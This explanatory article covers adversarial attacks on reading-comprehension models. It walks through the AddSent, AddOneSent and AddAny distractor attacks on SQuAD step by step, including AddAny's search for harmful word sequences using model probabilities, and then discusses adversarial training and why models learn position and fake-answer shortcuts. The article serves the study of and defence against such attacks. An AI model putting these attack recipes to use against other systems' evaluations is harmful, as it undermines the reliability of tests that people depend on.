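# Training question-answering models on adversarial examples, and why the protection is limited to attacks like those in training

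## How reading-comprehension models are attacked and tested

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question using an accompanying passage. A model that scores well on ordinary test questions can still answer wrongly when someone adds a single misleading sentence to the passage. The usual remedy, which researchers have tried since 2017, is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked passages, paired with the right answers, to the training data so that the model learns to answer correctly despite the attack. This works well against attacks like those in the training data and often poorly against others. How far the protection reaches depends a good deal on what counts as a different attack.

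### The task and its scores

Much of the research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) had crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and understand that "under" indicates a cause, not a place.

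Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. The model selects an answer by assigning probabilities to the possible spans and outputting the most likely one. Some systems predict the first and last words of the span independently, including BiDAF, a 2016 neural network that appears in much of the early work.

Two scores are standard. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the output equals a reference answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

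$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction. Both scores leave out punctuation and articles. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model outputs "monsoon trough", exact match is 0, but $P$ is 1 and $R$ is 2/4, so F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. The published figure is the average over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's clean score is its score on the original questions, with no attack.

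In version 1.1 of SQuAD, the passage always contains the answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) partly attribute models' trouble with misleading sentences to this guarantee, because a model only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, not check that the text supports it. Their version 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, although it contains a plausible answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 nearby. A strong system that scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 scored 66.3 when trained and tested on version 2.0.

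### Two opposite failures

An adversarial example, in reading, is a test or training item that someone has altered to make a model fail while a human reader still finds the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, put this formally. An adversary is a function $A$ that takes a passage $p$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, and in some cases the model $f$ as well, and returns an altered item $(p', q', a')$. A person must still judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$, and the altered item must stay close to the original. The attacked score is the average over the altered test set:

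$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

where $v$ is the F1 of the model's answer on one item. If people could no longer find the answer either, a low score would be no fault of the model.

Oversensitivity and overstability are opposite failures. An oversensitive model changes its answer after an edit that preserves the meaning. Image classifiers are oversensitive when pixel noise invisible to people changes their output. An overstable model treats text as if its meaning were the same after an edit that changes it. Jia and Liang give the example of "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which an overstable model treats as the same even though they differ in who moved and when.

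Both failures occur in question answering. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018 generated paraphrases of an input until the model's prediction changed, discarding those that strayed too far in meaning. From the successful paraphrases they derived general rewriting rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which", and people then selected the rules that exposed real faults. Larger language models still have this problem. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making harmless edits, reports that even a doubled space or a typing error can change a model's answer. It also shows that average accuracy can hide such changes. Swapping easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, yet changed around fifty answers on each, because some correct answers became wrong and some wrong answers happened to become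 correct.

Jia and Liang chose to target overstability, partly for practical reasons. Most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and it is hard to build a program that paraphrases reliably. Adding a sentence about something else avoids this problem because it leaves the original passage and its answer intact. The added sentence is called a distractor, meaning text that resembles an answer to the question but does not answer it.

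*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) combines both kinds of alteration in one dataset. Its training set has 51,696 items in which the meaning differs, drawn from Jia and Liang's attack and the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and 23,579 items in which synonyms replace words in the question or in the sentence containing the answer.

### AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny

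AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, produces a separate distractor for each question. One example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Altered question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which related words lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the original item.
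2. **Fake answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, and each type has a fake answer that the researchers chose by hand. For people's names it is "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the ABC question counts as a proper noun outside the named-entity categories, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Declarative sentence.** Roughly 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
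4. **Human correction.** Five crowdworkers independently repair the sentence, which yields up to five versions. Three more workers remove any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.
5. **Worst case.** The program appends each surviving version to the end of the passage, runs the model, and keeps the version that leads to the worst answer. If no version survives, the item stays as it was.

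The finished distractor shares "division", "handles" and "television distribution" with the question, but it is about a different network and market, so the correct answer doesn't change. Jia and Liang describe placing the distractor at the end of the passage as somewhat arbitrary. A distractor at the start would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The fixed position and list of fake answers make the attack easy to build, but they also give every distractor features that a model can learn to recognise.

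AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence instead of the one that lowers the model's score most. It needs no access to the model, so it tests every model on the same distractors.

AddAny drops the requirement of grammar. It searches for any sequence of ten words, $s = w_1 \ldots w_{10}$, that does the most harm at the end of the passage. The search starts from random common English words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position $i$ it assembles a candidate set $W$ from 20 randomly sampled common words and all the words of the question, tries each candidate $x$ in turn, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1:

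$$w_i \leftarrow \arg\min_{x \in W}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat a \sim f(p+s_x,\,q)}\big[F_1(\hat a, a)\big]$$

where $s_x$ is the sequence with $x$ in position $i$, and $\hat a$ ranges over the possible answers with the probabilities that the model gives them. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer has no word in common with the correct one. Otherwise it makes up to six passes over the sequence, and after the third it adds four fresh random starting points. The result is gibberish full of question words. AddAny can take thousands of queries for one question, and it needs the model's probabilities where AddSent needs only its answers. A variant, AddCommon, runs the same search but leaves the question's words out of the candidate set.

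### The damage in 2017

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. Adding a random approved sentence thus accounts for about 29 of the 39 points lost under AddSent, and choosing the worst sentence for each model accounts for the other 10.

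AddAny and AddCommon went only to four systems, partly because not every model exposed its probabilities. The four were BiDAF and a contemporary, Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models. These are their F1 scores:

| Attack | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
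| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

A higher clean score bought little protection. The BiDAF ensemble was the best of the four on ordinary questions and the worst under AddAny.

The errors are consistent with overstability. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF ensemble correctly answered John Elway until the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the end of the passage, and then it answered Jeff Dean. When AddSent turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the distractor in 96.6% of cases. Word matching also helps explain which questions models still answered correctly. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence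 with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it began to get wrong. Models were also more likely to keep answering short questions correctly, presumably because changing one word of a short question leaves the distractor with little in common with it. But overlap with the question cannot be the whole explanation, since AddCommon lowered the four-model average to 46.1 without deliberately using any of the question's words.

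Jia and Liang checked whether the altered passages were still fair by having three crowdworkers answer each question and taking the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent score overstates the attack's effect on people because it takes the worst result over as many as five versions of the same item, and at least one group will often make a mistake unrelated to the distractor. Only 27.3% of the human errors under attack came from the distractor. The researchers also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found one distractor that arguably did answer the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

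All sixteen models date from 2016 and 2017, so their scores are no guide to how a current language model would handle the same passages. The attack still lowered the scores of the next generation of models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA-base, a network of 110 million parameters that was trained on large amounts of general text and then on SQuAD. Its exact-match score fell from 85.46 on ordinary questions to 68.90 under AddSent. The score of ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, fell from 78.16 to 53.99. Exact match is a stricter measure than F1, so these losses can't be compared point for point with those of 2017, but they are clearly smaller. Both networks are tiny by the standards of 2026.

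### Two ways to train on attacks

The simpler defence is adversarial data augmentation. Developers run an attack once over the training passages, keep the correct answers as labels, and train on the original data $D$ and the attacked data $D_{\text{adv}}$ together:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(p,q,a)\, \in\, D\, \cup\, D_{\text{adv}}} L(\theta;\, p, q, a)$$

The model's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF this way, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost on AddSent but little of what it lost on a modified version of the attack. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that augmentation does not guarantee robustness against new kinds of attack.

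A fixed set of adversarial examples may also no longer be the most harmful after retraining, because it was made against the old model. AddAny's word sequences are tailored to one model. Those built against the BiDAF ensemble reduce its score to 2.7 F1 but leave the single Match-LSTM at 48.8, whereas sequences built against the single Match-LSTM reduce it to 7.6. AddSent's distractors transfer much better between models. Those built against the BiDAF ensemble leave the single Match-LSTM at 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scores on distractors built against it.

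Iterative adversarial training addresses this by generating new adversarial examples against the model as it learns. In an early form from image recognition, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on a loss with two equal parts, one for the clean image and one for an attacked copy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). They made the copy by shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raised the current model's loss. On handwritten digits, the error rate under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

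Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the approach its general form, a min-max problem. Their version is about images $x$ with labels $y$ and perturbations $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For a reading model under attack by distractors, the corresponding objective is

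$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,q,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}(p,q,a)} L(\theta;\, p+s,\, q,\, a)\Big]$$

For each question, the attack finds the permitted distractor $s$ that raises the loss most, which is the inner maximisation. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the loss as small as possible with that distractor in place, which is the outer minimisation. The two steps alternate because every adjustment of the parameters can change which distractor is worst.

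If the loss stays small for every change in the set $\mathcal{S}$, the model is guaranteed not to fail on any of them, but the guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. For images, Mądry and colleagues let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every perturbation that changes no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. For text, the natural choice would be all sentences that do not contradict the correct answer, but nobody can list those or search through them completely.

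The other obstacle is the time and labor needed to generate adversarial text. An image attack can quickly compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how to shift each pixel. AddSent needs crowdworkers, and AddAny needs thousands of queries for a single question. Jia and Liang judged these attacks too slow to generate new examples at every training step. Augmentation replaces the inner maximum with an example from a fixed stock, which may be far from the worst case. Iterative training comes closer to the worst case within $\mathcal{S}$ but does not enlarge $\mathcal{S}$.

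### Measuring what training restores

Raw scores are awkward to compare across experiments, since the models start from different levels and the attacks do different amounts of damage. The recovered share puts them on one scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{attacked score after} - \text{attacked score before}}{\text{clean score before} - \text{attacked score before}}$$

"Before" and "after" refer to the retraining. If a model's score falls from 80 on clean questions to 40 under attack, and retraining raises the attacked score to 70, the model has regained 30 of the 40 lost points, a recovered share of 75%. A share of zero means retraining didn't change the attacked score, and a negative share means retraining lowered it.

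The figure leaves out the clean score after retraining, which may have dropped, so that score should be reported beside it. The figure is also unstable when the attack did little harm. If an attack lowers the score by two points, a gain of one point gives a figure of 50%. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh use a similar measure, the percentage by which the gap between clean and attacked scores closes. That gap also narrows when the clean score falls, so a model can improve on their measure by getting worse at ordinary questions.

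A recovered share means little without the attack it refers to. Suppose developers have trained a model on AddSent distractors, always at the end of the passage. They can then test it in three ways, each further from the training data:

| Test | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same attack | The passages and questions | AddSent distractors for unseen questions, again at the end |
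| A variant of the attack | A detail of the procedure | The distractor at the start of the passage, or a new list of fake answers |
| Another attack family | The kind of change | A reworded question, or typing errors |

A model that recovers a large share of its lost accuracy on new examples of the same attack may have become better at reading, or it may equally have learned to ignore the last sentence, where the distractor was placed during training. Moving the distractor to the start of the passage can distinguish between these explanations. Other kinds of attack require different skills. A model that has learned to discount added text has had no practice with reworded questions, and may be as oversensitive to them as before.

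The boundaries between kinds of attack are not always sharp. AddAny belongs to the same family as AddSent because both add text to the passage, but it generates that text in a completely different way. For a model trained on AddSent, AddAny is a harder test than moving the added sentence and an easier one than an attack from another family. Transfer means protection against an attack that was not in the training data, so a good score on new AddSent examples is not evidence of transfer.

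## The first retraining experiment, 2017

After measuring how much their attacks lowered models' scores, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on attacked passages. The retraining protected it well against AddSent but only slightly against a modified version of that attack.

### Retraining BiDAF

The full AddSent procedure was too expensive to run on all of SQuAD's nearly 90,000 training questions, since having five crowdworkers correct each distractor would have meant well over 400,000 edits. Jia and Liang therefore ran only the automatic steps, in which a program creates a distractor by altering the question, picking a fake answer and combining the two into a statement. They added one distractor to the end of each question's passage, without having anyone correct its grammar or check that it left the right answer unchanged.

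They then trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original and attacked items together. As a control, they trained a second BiDAF on the original data alone. Their earlier tests had used parameters released by BiDAF's developers, so without the control, a difference in scores might have come from the way they ran the training. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on original and attacked data | Recovered share |
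|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 75.8 | 75.1 | |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 87% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 12% |

The recovered shares follow from the scores:

$$\text{AddSent: } \frac{70.4-34.8}{75.8-34.8} = \frac{35.6}{41.0} \approx 87\%$$

$$\text{AddSentMod: } \frac{39.2-34.3}{75.8-34.3} = \frac{4.9}{41.5} \approx 12\%$$

With 1,000 test questions, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. The drop of 0.7 on clean questions could easily be due to chance. The gain of 4.9 on AddSentMod is probably real, but the model still scores 35.9 points lower there than on clean questions.

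The protection against AddSent extended a little beyond the training sentences. The test questions were new, crowdworkers had corrected the test distractors, and the attack used whichever version hurt the model's answer most. The model had trained only on uncorrected, unselected sentences, but it still recovered most of its accuracy.

### AddSentMod

AddSentMod differs from AddSent in two ways. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage instead of the end, and it takes the fake answers from a different list. For example, the fake name for a person is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". In the Super Bowl example, the passage would open with a sentence about quarterback Charles Babbage and his jersey number in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Someone who notices that this is the wrong event can dismiss the sentence as easily at the beginning as at the end.

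The control model scored 34.8 on AddSent and 34.3 on AddSentMod, so AddSentMod is about as hard as AddSent for a model trained on neither. The retrained model's 31.2-point gap between the two must therefore come from what it learned from the attacked passages. Jia and Liang suggest that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. They infer this from the scores and do not report which words the retrained model chose when it was wrong.

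A high AddSent score can therefore reflect a model's training data more than how well it reads. In *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) reports that an ensemble based on BERT, a network that Google trained on large amounts of general text, scored 91.5 F1 on clean questions and 61.1 under AddSent. The retrained BiDAF scored 9 points higher than the ensemble under AddSent, although its clean score was 16 points lower.

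### How a fixed attack creates a shortcut

A shortcut is a surface cue in the training data that lets a model find the right answer without the understanding the task is meant to test. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, argue that AddSent adds two shortcuts to the training data. The last sentence of an attacked passage never contains the correct answer, and the fake answers, which come from a fixed set, are always wrong.

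A small invented training set shows why a model would learn these cues. It has three questions, each with a two-sentence passage and a distractor of the kind AddSent produces:

| Question | Original passage | Correct answer | Distractor added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the bridge at Orsby? | The Orsby crossing is the work of Maria Lund. It opened in 1904. | Maria Lund | Jeff Dean designed the bridge at Velm. |
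| Who paid for the repair of Orsby mill? | Orsby mill burned down in 1911. Peter Holt met the cost of rebuilding it. | Peter Holt | Jeff Dean paid for the repair of Velm mill. |
| What town did the poet move to in 1920? | In 1920 the poet left for Quill. She stayed for nine years. | Quill | The poet moved to the town of Chicago in 1921. |

With and without the distractors, this makes six training items. Suppose the model starts out with word matching. It considers only phrases of the right type, here people or towns, and picks the one whose sentence shares the most words with the question. This works on every original passage and fails on every attacked one. The table compares it with three other rules, and the last column shows how each would do if the distractors came first and contained new fake answers:

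| Rule | Original items | Attacked items | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Word matching, but skip the last sentence | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Word matching, but never answer "Jeff Dean" or "Chicago" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Check that the sentence is about the right place and year | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A model can get a perfect score on the training items either by reading properly or by rejecting two names, so the training data doesn't favour proper reading. Learning the names also requires much less change in a model that already matches words.

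A neural network adjusts probabilities instead of following written rules, but the effect is similar. Suppose that on the attacked bridge question the model gives "Jeff Dean" a probability of 0.7, "Maria Lund" 0.2 and all other answers 0.1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If training lowers the probability of "Jeff Dean" to zero and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged, "Maria Lund" rises to $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$. The loss falls to about 0.41, even though the model still can't tell Orsby from Velm.

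In the original passages, the last sentence sometimes contains the answer, as in the mill question, which provides some evidence against skipping it. But its position is still a strong cue. If a fifth of the original questions had their answer in the last sentence, then in a training set that was half original and half attacked, the last sentence would contain the answer only a tenth of the time. The retrained BiDAF's clean score barely fell, so it probably hadn't learned to skip every last sentence. It may have learned to avoid answering from a last sentence that also looked like a distractor, for example because it repeated most of the question.

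### Evidence that models learn the easier cue

Later experiments without distractors confirm that reading-comprehension models readily learn where answers tend to be. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BiDAF on only the SQuAD questions whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage, which were 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. The model scored 72.91 F1 on test questions of the same kind, but 4.34 when the answer was anywhere else. BiDAF scored 70.52 on the full test set after training on a random sample of the same size, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop.

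The first-sentence questions contained enough information for the model to learn to find answers in the rest of the passage. Ko and colleagues showed this by combining BiDAF's predictions during training with those of a simple predictor based only on which sentence held the answers. Since the predictor already accounted for position, BiDAF had to learn other ways of finding the answer to reduce the loss further. Tested without the predictor, BiDAF scored 60.77 on answers outside the first sentence, up from 4.34. Its score on first-sentence answers fell from 72.91 to 66.79.

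This is a more extreme case than AddSent training, because every item had its answer in the same sentence position. Jia and Liang kept all the original passages in the training data, and the answers in those passages appeared throughout. The result shows that BiDAF can come to depend almost completely on position, but not how much the model retrained in 2017 did.

Models may even prefer position when other shortcuts work equally well. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on questions that a model could answer in any of three ways:

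- by looking in the first sentence;
- by finding the sentence with the longest run of words in common with the question;
- by picking the only name or other entity of the right type.

The networks then answered questions where only one of these shortcuts worked. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people had typed into Google, they scored highest when that shortcut was position. Most of the rise in these scores came in the first few hundred training steps. The networks also scored higher when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

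Shinoda and colleagues also estimated how easy each shortcut is to learn, using the number of bits needed to encode the correct answers while a model learns from them. Easier shortcuts need fewer bits. On Natural Questions, BERT needed about 6,300 bits for position and about 12,000 for each of the other two. The differences were much smaller on SQuAD, where RoBERTa needed fewer bits for word matching than for position. How biased models are toward position therefore depends on the dataset and the network.

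*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared shortcuts with a skill closer to real reading, recognising the same meaning in different words. The researchers reworded SQuAD questions by machine translation and made two versions of each item. In the harder version, the passage mentioned several people, dates or places that fitted the question word, so a model had to recognise the paraphrase to choose between them. In the easier version, they deleted the sentences with the competing candidates, so a model could answer a "who" question by finding the only person mentioned. BERT reached 90% F1 on the easier training questions after 250 steps and on the harder ones after 350. When the researchers limited how many units of its final layer BERT could use, it needed 96 units to reach 91% on the easier questions and 384 on the harder ones.

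The mix of training questions also mattered. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on the harder test questions after training only on questions of that kind, but 55 when 90% of its training questions had the shortcut. So BiDAF can learn to recognise paraphrases, and Lai and colleagues argue that a large share of shortcut questions hinders this by favouring the simpler method early in training. Similarly, a model trained on AddSent examples can learn either to tell one entity or year from another or to spot distractors by their position and the few names they contain.

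### Limits of the experiment

Jia and Liang retrained one model and tested it on one variant of the attack. The variant changed both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so the score of 39.2 does not show which change did more harm. Later experiments changed them separately.

The overall result holds for at least one stronger model. Wang and Bansal repeated the test on an extended version of BiDAF that scored 84.65 on clean data, using attacked passages for 20% of the training data. Based on their scores, training on AddSent recovered about 88% of the accuracy lost on AddSent and 11% of the accuracy lost on AddSentMod, almost the same as in 2017. Their model shared much of BiDAF's design, so this is weaker evidence about models built in other ways.

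The experiment also used a fixed set of attacked passages, since Jia and Liang judged the attacks too slow to rerun at every training step. Rerunning them would probably have made little difference. The automatic steps of AddSent do not use the model, so they would produce essentially the same distractor each time. The full procedure uses the model's answers only to choose among up to five corrected versions of one sentence. These versions would normally have the same fake answer, and all would go at the end of the passage, so iterative training on AddSent would have left both cues in place.

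In his 2020 thesis, Jia calls a high score "trivial" to achieve when developers know in advance how the test distractors are made, because they can add similar ones to the training data. With typing errors and word substitutions, he says, developers may know exactly which changes are allowed and still struggle, because the changes combine in too many ways to train on them all. But he also sees a problem with telling developers nothing about the test, since the range of possible distractors is so large that it's unclear what they should work on. In his view, researchers seemed to lack a way to generate many different distractors automatically.

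## Varying the training attack, from 2018

Two years before Jia wrote about the difficulty of generating varied distractors automatically, Wang and Bansal had done so to a limited extent. They kept most of AddSent but varied the distractor's position and its fake answer, the two features that a model could use as shortcuts. After training on these examples, their model performed about equally well with distractors at the start and at the end of the passage.

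### AddSentDiverse

The new procedure, AddSentDiverse, alters the question and turns it into a statement as AddSent does. It differs in two steps:

1. **Fake answer.** The program sorts all the answers in SQuAD's training data by type, such as person or location. It then picks one at random that has the same type as the correct answer, instead of using a fixed one.
2. **Position.** The program inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage instead of at the end.

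*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (Maharana and Bansal, 2020) gives the example distractor "D-Day is located in the country of Sri Lanka" for the question "In what country is Normandy located?"

There are so many possible fake answers that few appear in distractors often enough for a model to learn to reject them. Each is also the correct answer to some other training question, so a model that never answered "Sri Lanka" would get the question with that answer wrong.

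A short calculation shows why random placement removes the position cue. Suppose a passage has $n$ sentences and the answer is in sentence $X$. The distractor can go in any of $n+1$ places, and $X$ of them are before the answer. The distractor therefore pushes the answer back by one sentence with probability $X/(n+1)$. If $X'$ is the answer's new position, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X'] = X + \frac{X}{n+1} = X\,\frac{n+2}{n+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[X']}{n+2} = \frac{X}{n+1}$$

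The passage now has $n+1$ sentences, so on average the answer keeps the same position relative to the passage's length.

If the answer to a question is equally likely to be in any sentence of a five-sentence passage, the last sentence contains it 20% of the time. If the distractor is always added at the end, the last sentence never contains the answer. With random placement, the last sentence contains the answer when the answer was in the original last sentence and the distractor was inserted somewhere before it. The probability is $\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{5}{6}=\frac{1}{6}$, the same as if the answer were equally likely to be in any of the six sentences. Answers in SQuAD are not spread this evenly, but Wang and Bansal plotted their positions, counting from the front and from the back, and found that random insertion left both distributions almost unchanged.

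### Results on four versions of AddSent

Wang and Bansal used BiDAF with self-attention, which lets a network relate each word of the passage to the others, and ELMo word vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. In January 2018 this model was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. They trained it on the original data alone and on two mixtures in which 20% of the items were attacked, one with AddSent distractors and the other with AddSentDiverse distractors.

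Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, they tested the models on two new variants. AddSentPrepend puts the distractor at the start of the passage, and AddSentRandom puts it at a random point. Both keep AddSent's usual fake answers. In every attacked test, the score comes from whichever version of the distractor did the most harm. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Position | Fake answers | Original data | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
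|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | | | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent | End | Usual | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| AddSentPrepend | Start | Usual | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| AddSentRandom | Random | Usual | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod | Start | New | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

For the model trained on AddSent, the recovered share falls from 88% on AddSent to 42% with the distractor placed randomly, 24% with it at the start, and 11% on AddSentMod. For the model trained on AddSentDiverse, the share is between 80% and 83% on all four tests. That model scores 2.6 points lower on AddSent than the model trained on AddSent, so a developer who tested only that attack would have chosen the less robust model.

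Wang and Bansal consider AddSentRandom the better test of whether a model recognises changes in meaning, because no rule about position can reliably identify the distractor. In 77% of its wrong answers on AddSentRandom, the AddSent-trained model chose words from the distractor. Even its score of 59.03 probably benefited from position, since some random distractors land at the end. Like the 2017 model, it probably hadn't learned to always ignore the final sentence, because its clean score fell by only 0.9 points.

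### Separating position from fake answers

These scores also help explain the failure in 2017, when Jia and Liang changed the position and the fake answers at the same time. AddSentPrepend changes only the position, and AddSentMod then changes the fake answers as well. The AddSent-trained model loses 27.6 points in the first step and 5.1 in the second:

$$\underbrace{79.55-51.96}_{\text{position}} = 27.59, \qquad \underbrace{51.96-46.85}_{\text{fake answers}} = 5.11$$

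Position thus accounts for about 84% of the total. If the same split applied to the 2017 BiDAF model, about 26 points of the 31-point gap between its AddSent and AddSentMod scores would come from position and about 5 from fake answers.

This estimate is rough because the 2017 model was weaker and about half its training items were attacked. The split may also depend on the order of the steps. Wang and Bansal did not test new fake answers with the distractor still at the end, where the model might have been able to reject it by position alone.

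They did study position more closely by training further models whose distractors all went in a particular place:

| Position in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

The random-placement scores differ by up to 0.6 points from those of AddSentDiverse in the main results, so differences of that size mean little. Most of the other differences are far larger. Models trained with the distractor at one end of the paragraph do best when the test distractor is also at that end, and much worse when it is at the other.

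Wang and Bansal predicted the results for the third and sixth sentences in advance. They assumed that a network reading in both directions learns how far distractors tend to be from the front and from the back of a passage. If $F$ and $B$ are these two distances in the training data, the model's suspicion of sentence $a$ in an $n$-sentence passage is

$$P(F=a) + P(B=n-a)$$

Here $F$ is 1 for the first sentence and $B$ is 0 for the last. Ideally, every sentence in a passage would have about the same value, and random placement comes close. SQuAD passages are typically three to seven sentences long, so the sixth sentence is often at or near the end. Wang and Bansal therefore expected training with distractors at the sixth sentence to work much better against distractors at the end, and training with them at the third sentence to work only slightly better. The gaps were 13.3 points for the sixth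 sentence and 2.7 points for the third.

Training with distractors in the middle of the passage recovered about 76% of the accuracy lost to distractors at either end, so protection can carry over to positions that were rare or absent in training. This model still did worse than the one trained with randomly placed distractors, which Wang and Bansal attribute to its giving less weight to the middle of a passage than to the ends.

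Two models trained with random placement differed in their fake answers. One used AddSent's fixed list, and the other drew fake answers from the training data. When tested with the usual fake answers at the start of the passage, they scored almost the same, 77.37 and 77.45. On AddSentMod, which has new fake answers in the same position, the model trained on the fixed list scored 73.65 and the other scored 77.06. Both comparisons suggest that memorising fake answers lowers the model's score by only a few points, much less than training with a fixed position does.

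### Synonyms and antonyms

Even after AddSentDiverse training, the model scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on clean questions. Wang and Bansal attribute part of this gap to the model's word vectors. GloVe and ELMo learn these vectors from the contexts words appear in, and antonyms often appear in similar contexts. For example, "domestic" and "foreign" both occur before "television distribution". Their vectors may therefore be too similar for the model to detect that a distractor has replaced one with the other.

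To address this, Wang and Bansal gave the model two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word. For a word in the question, they indicate whether the passage contains a synonym or an antonym of it, according to WordNet. For a word in the passage, they give the same information about the question. These are the F1 scores:

| Training data | Extra inputs | Clean questions | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
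| Original | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

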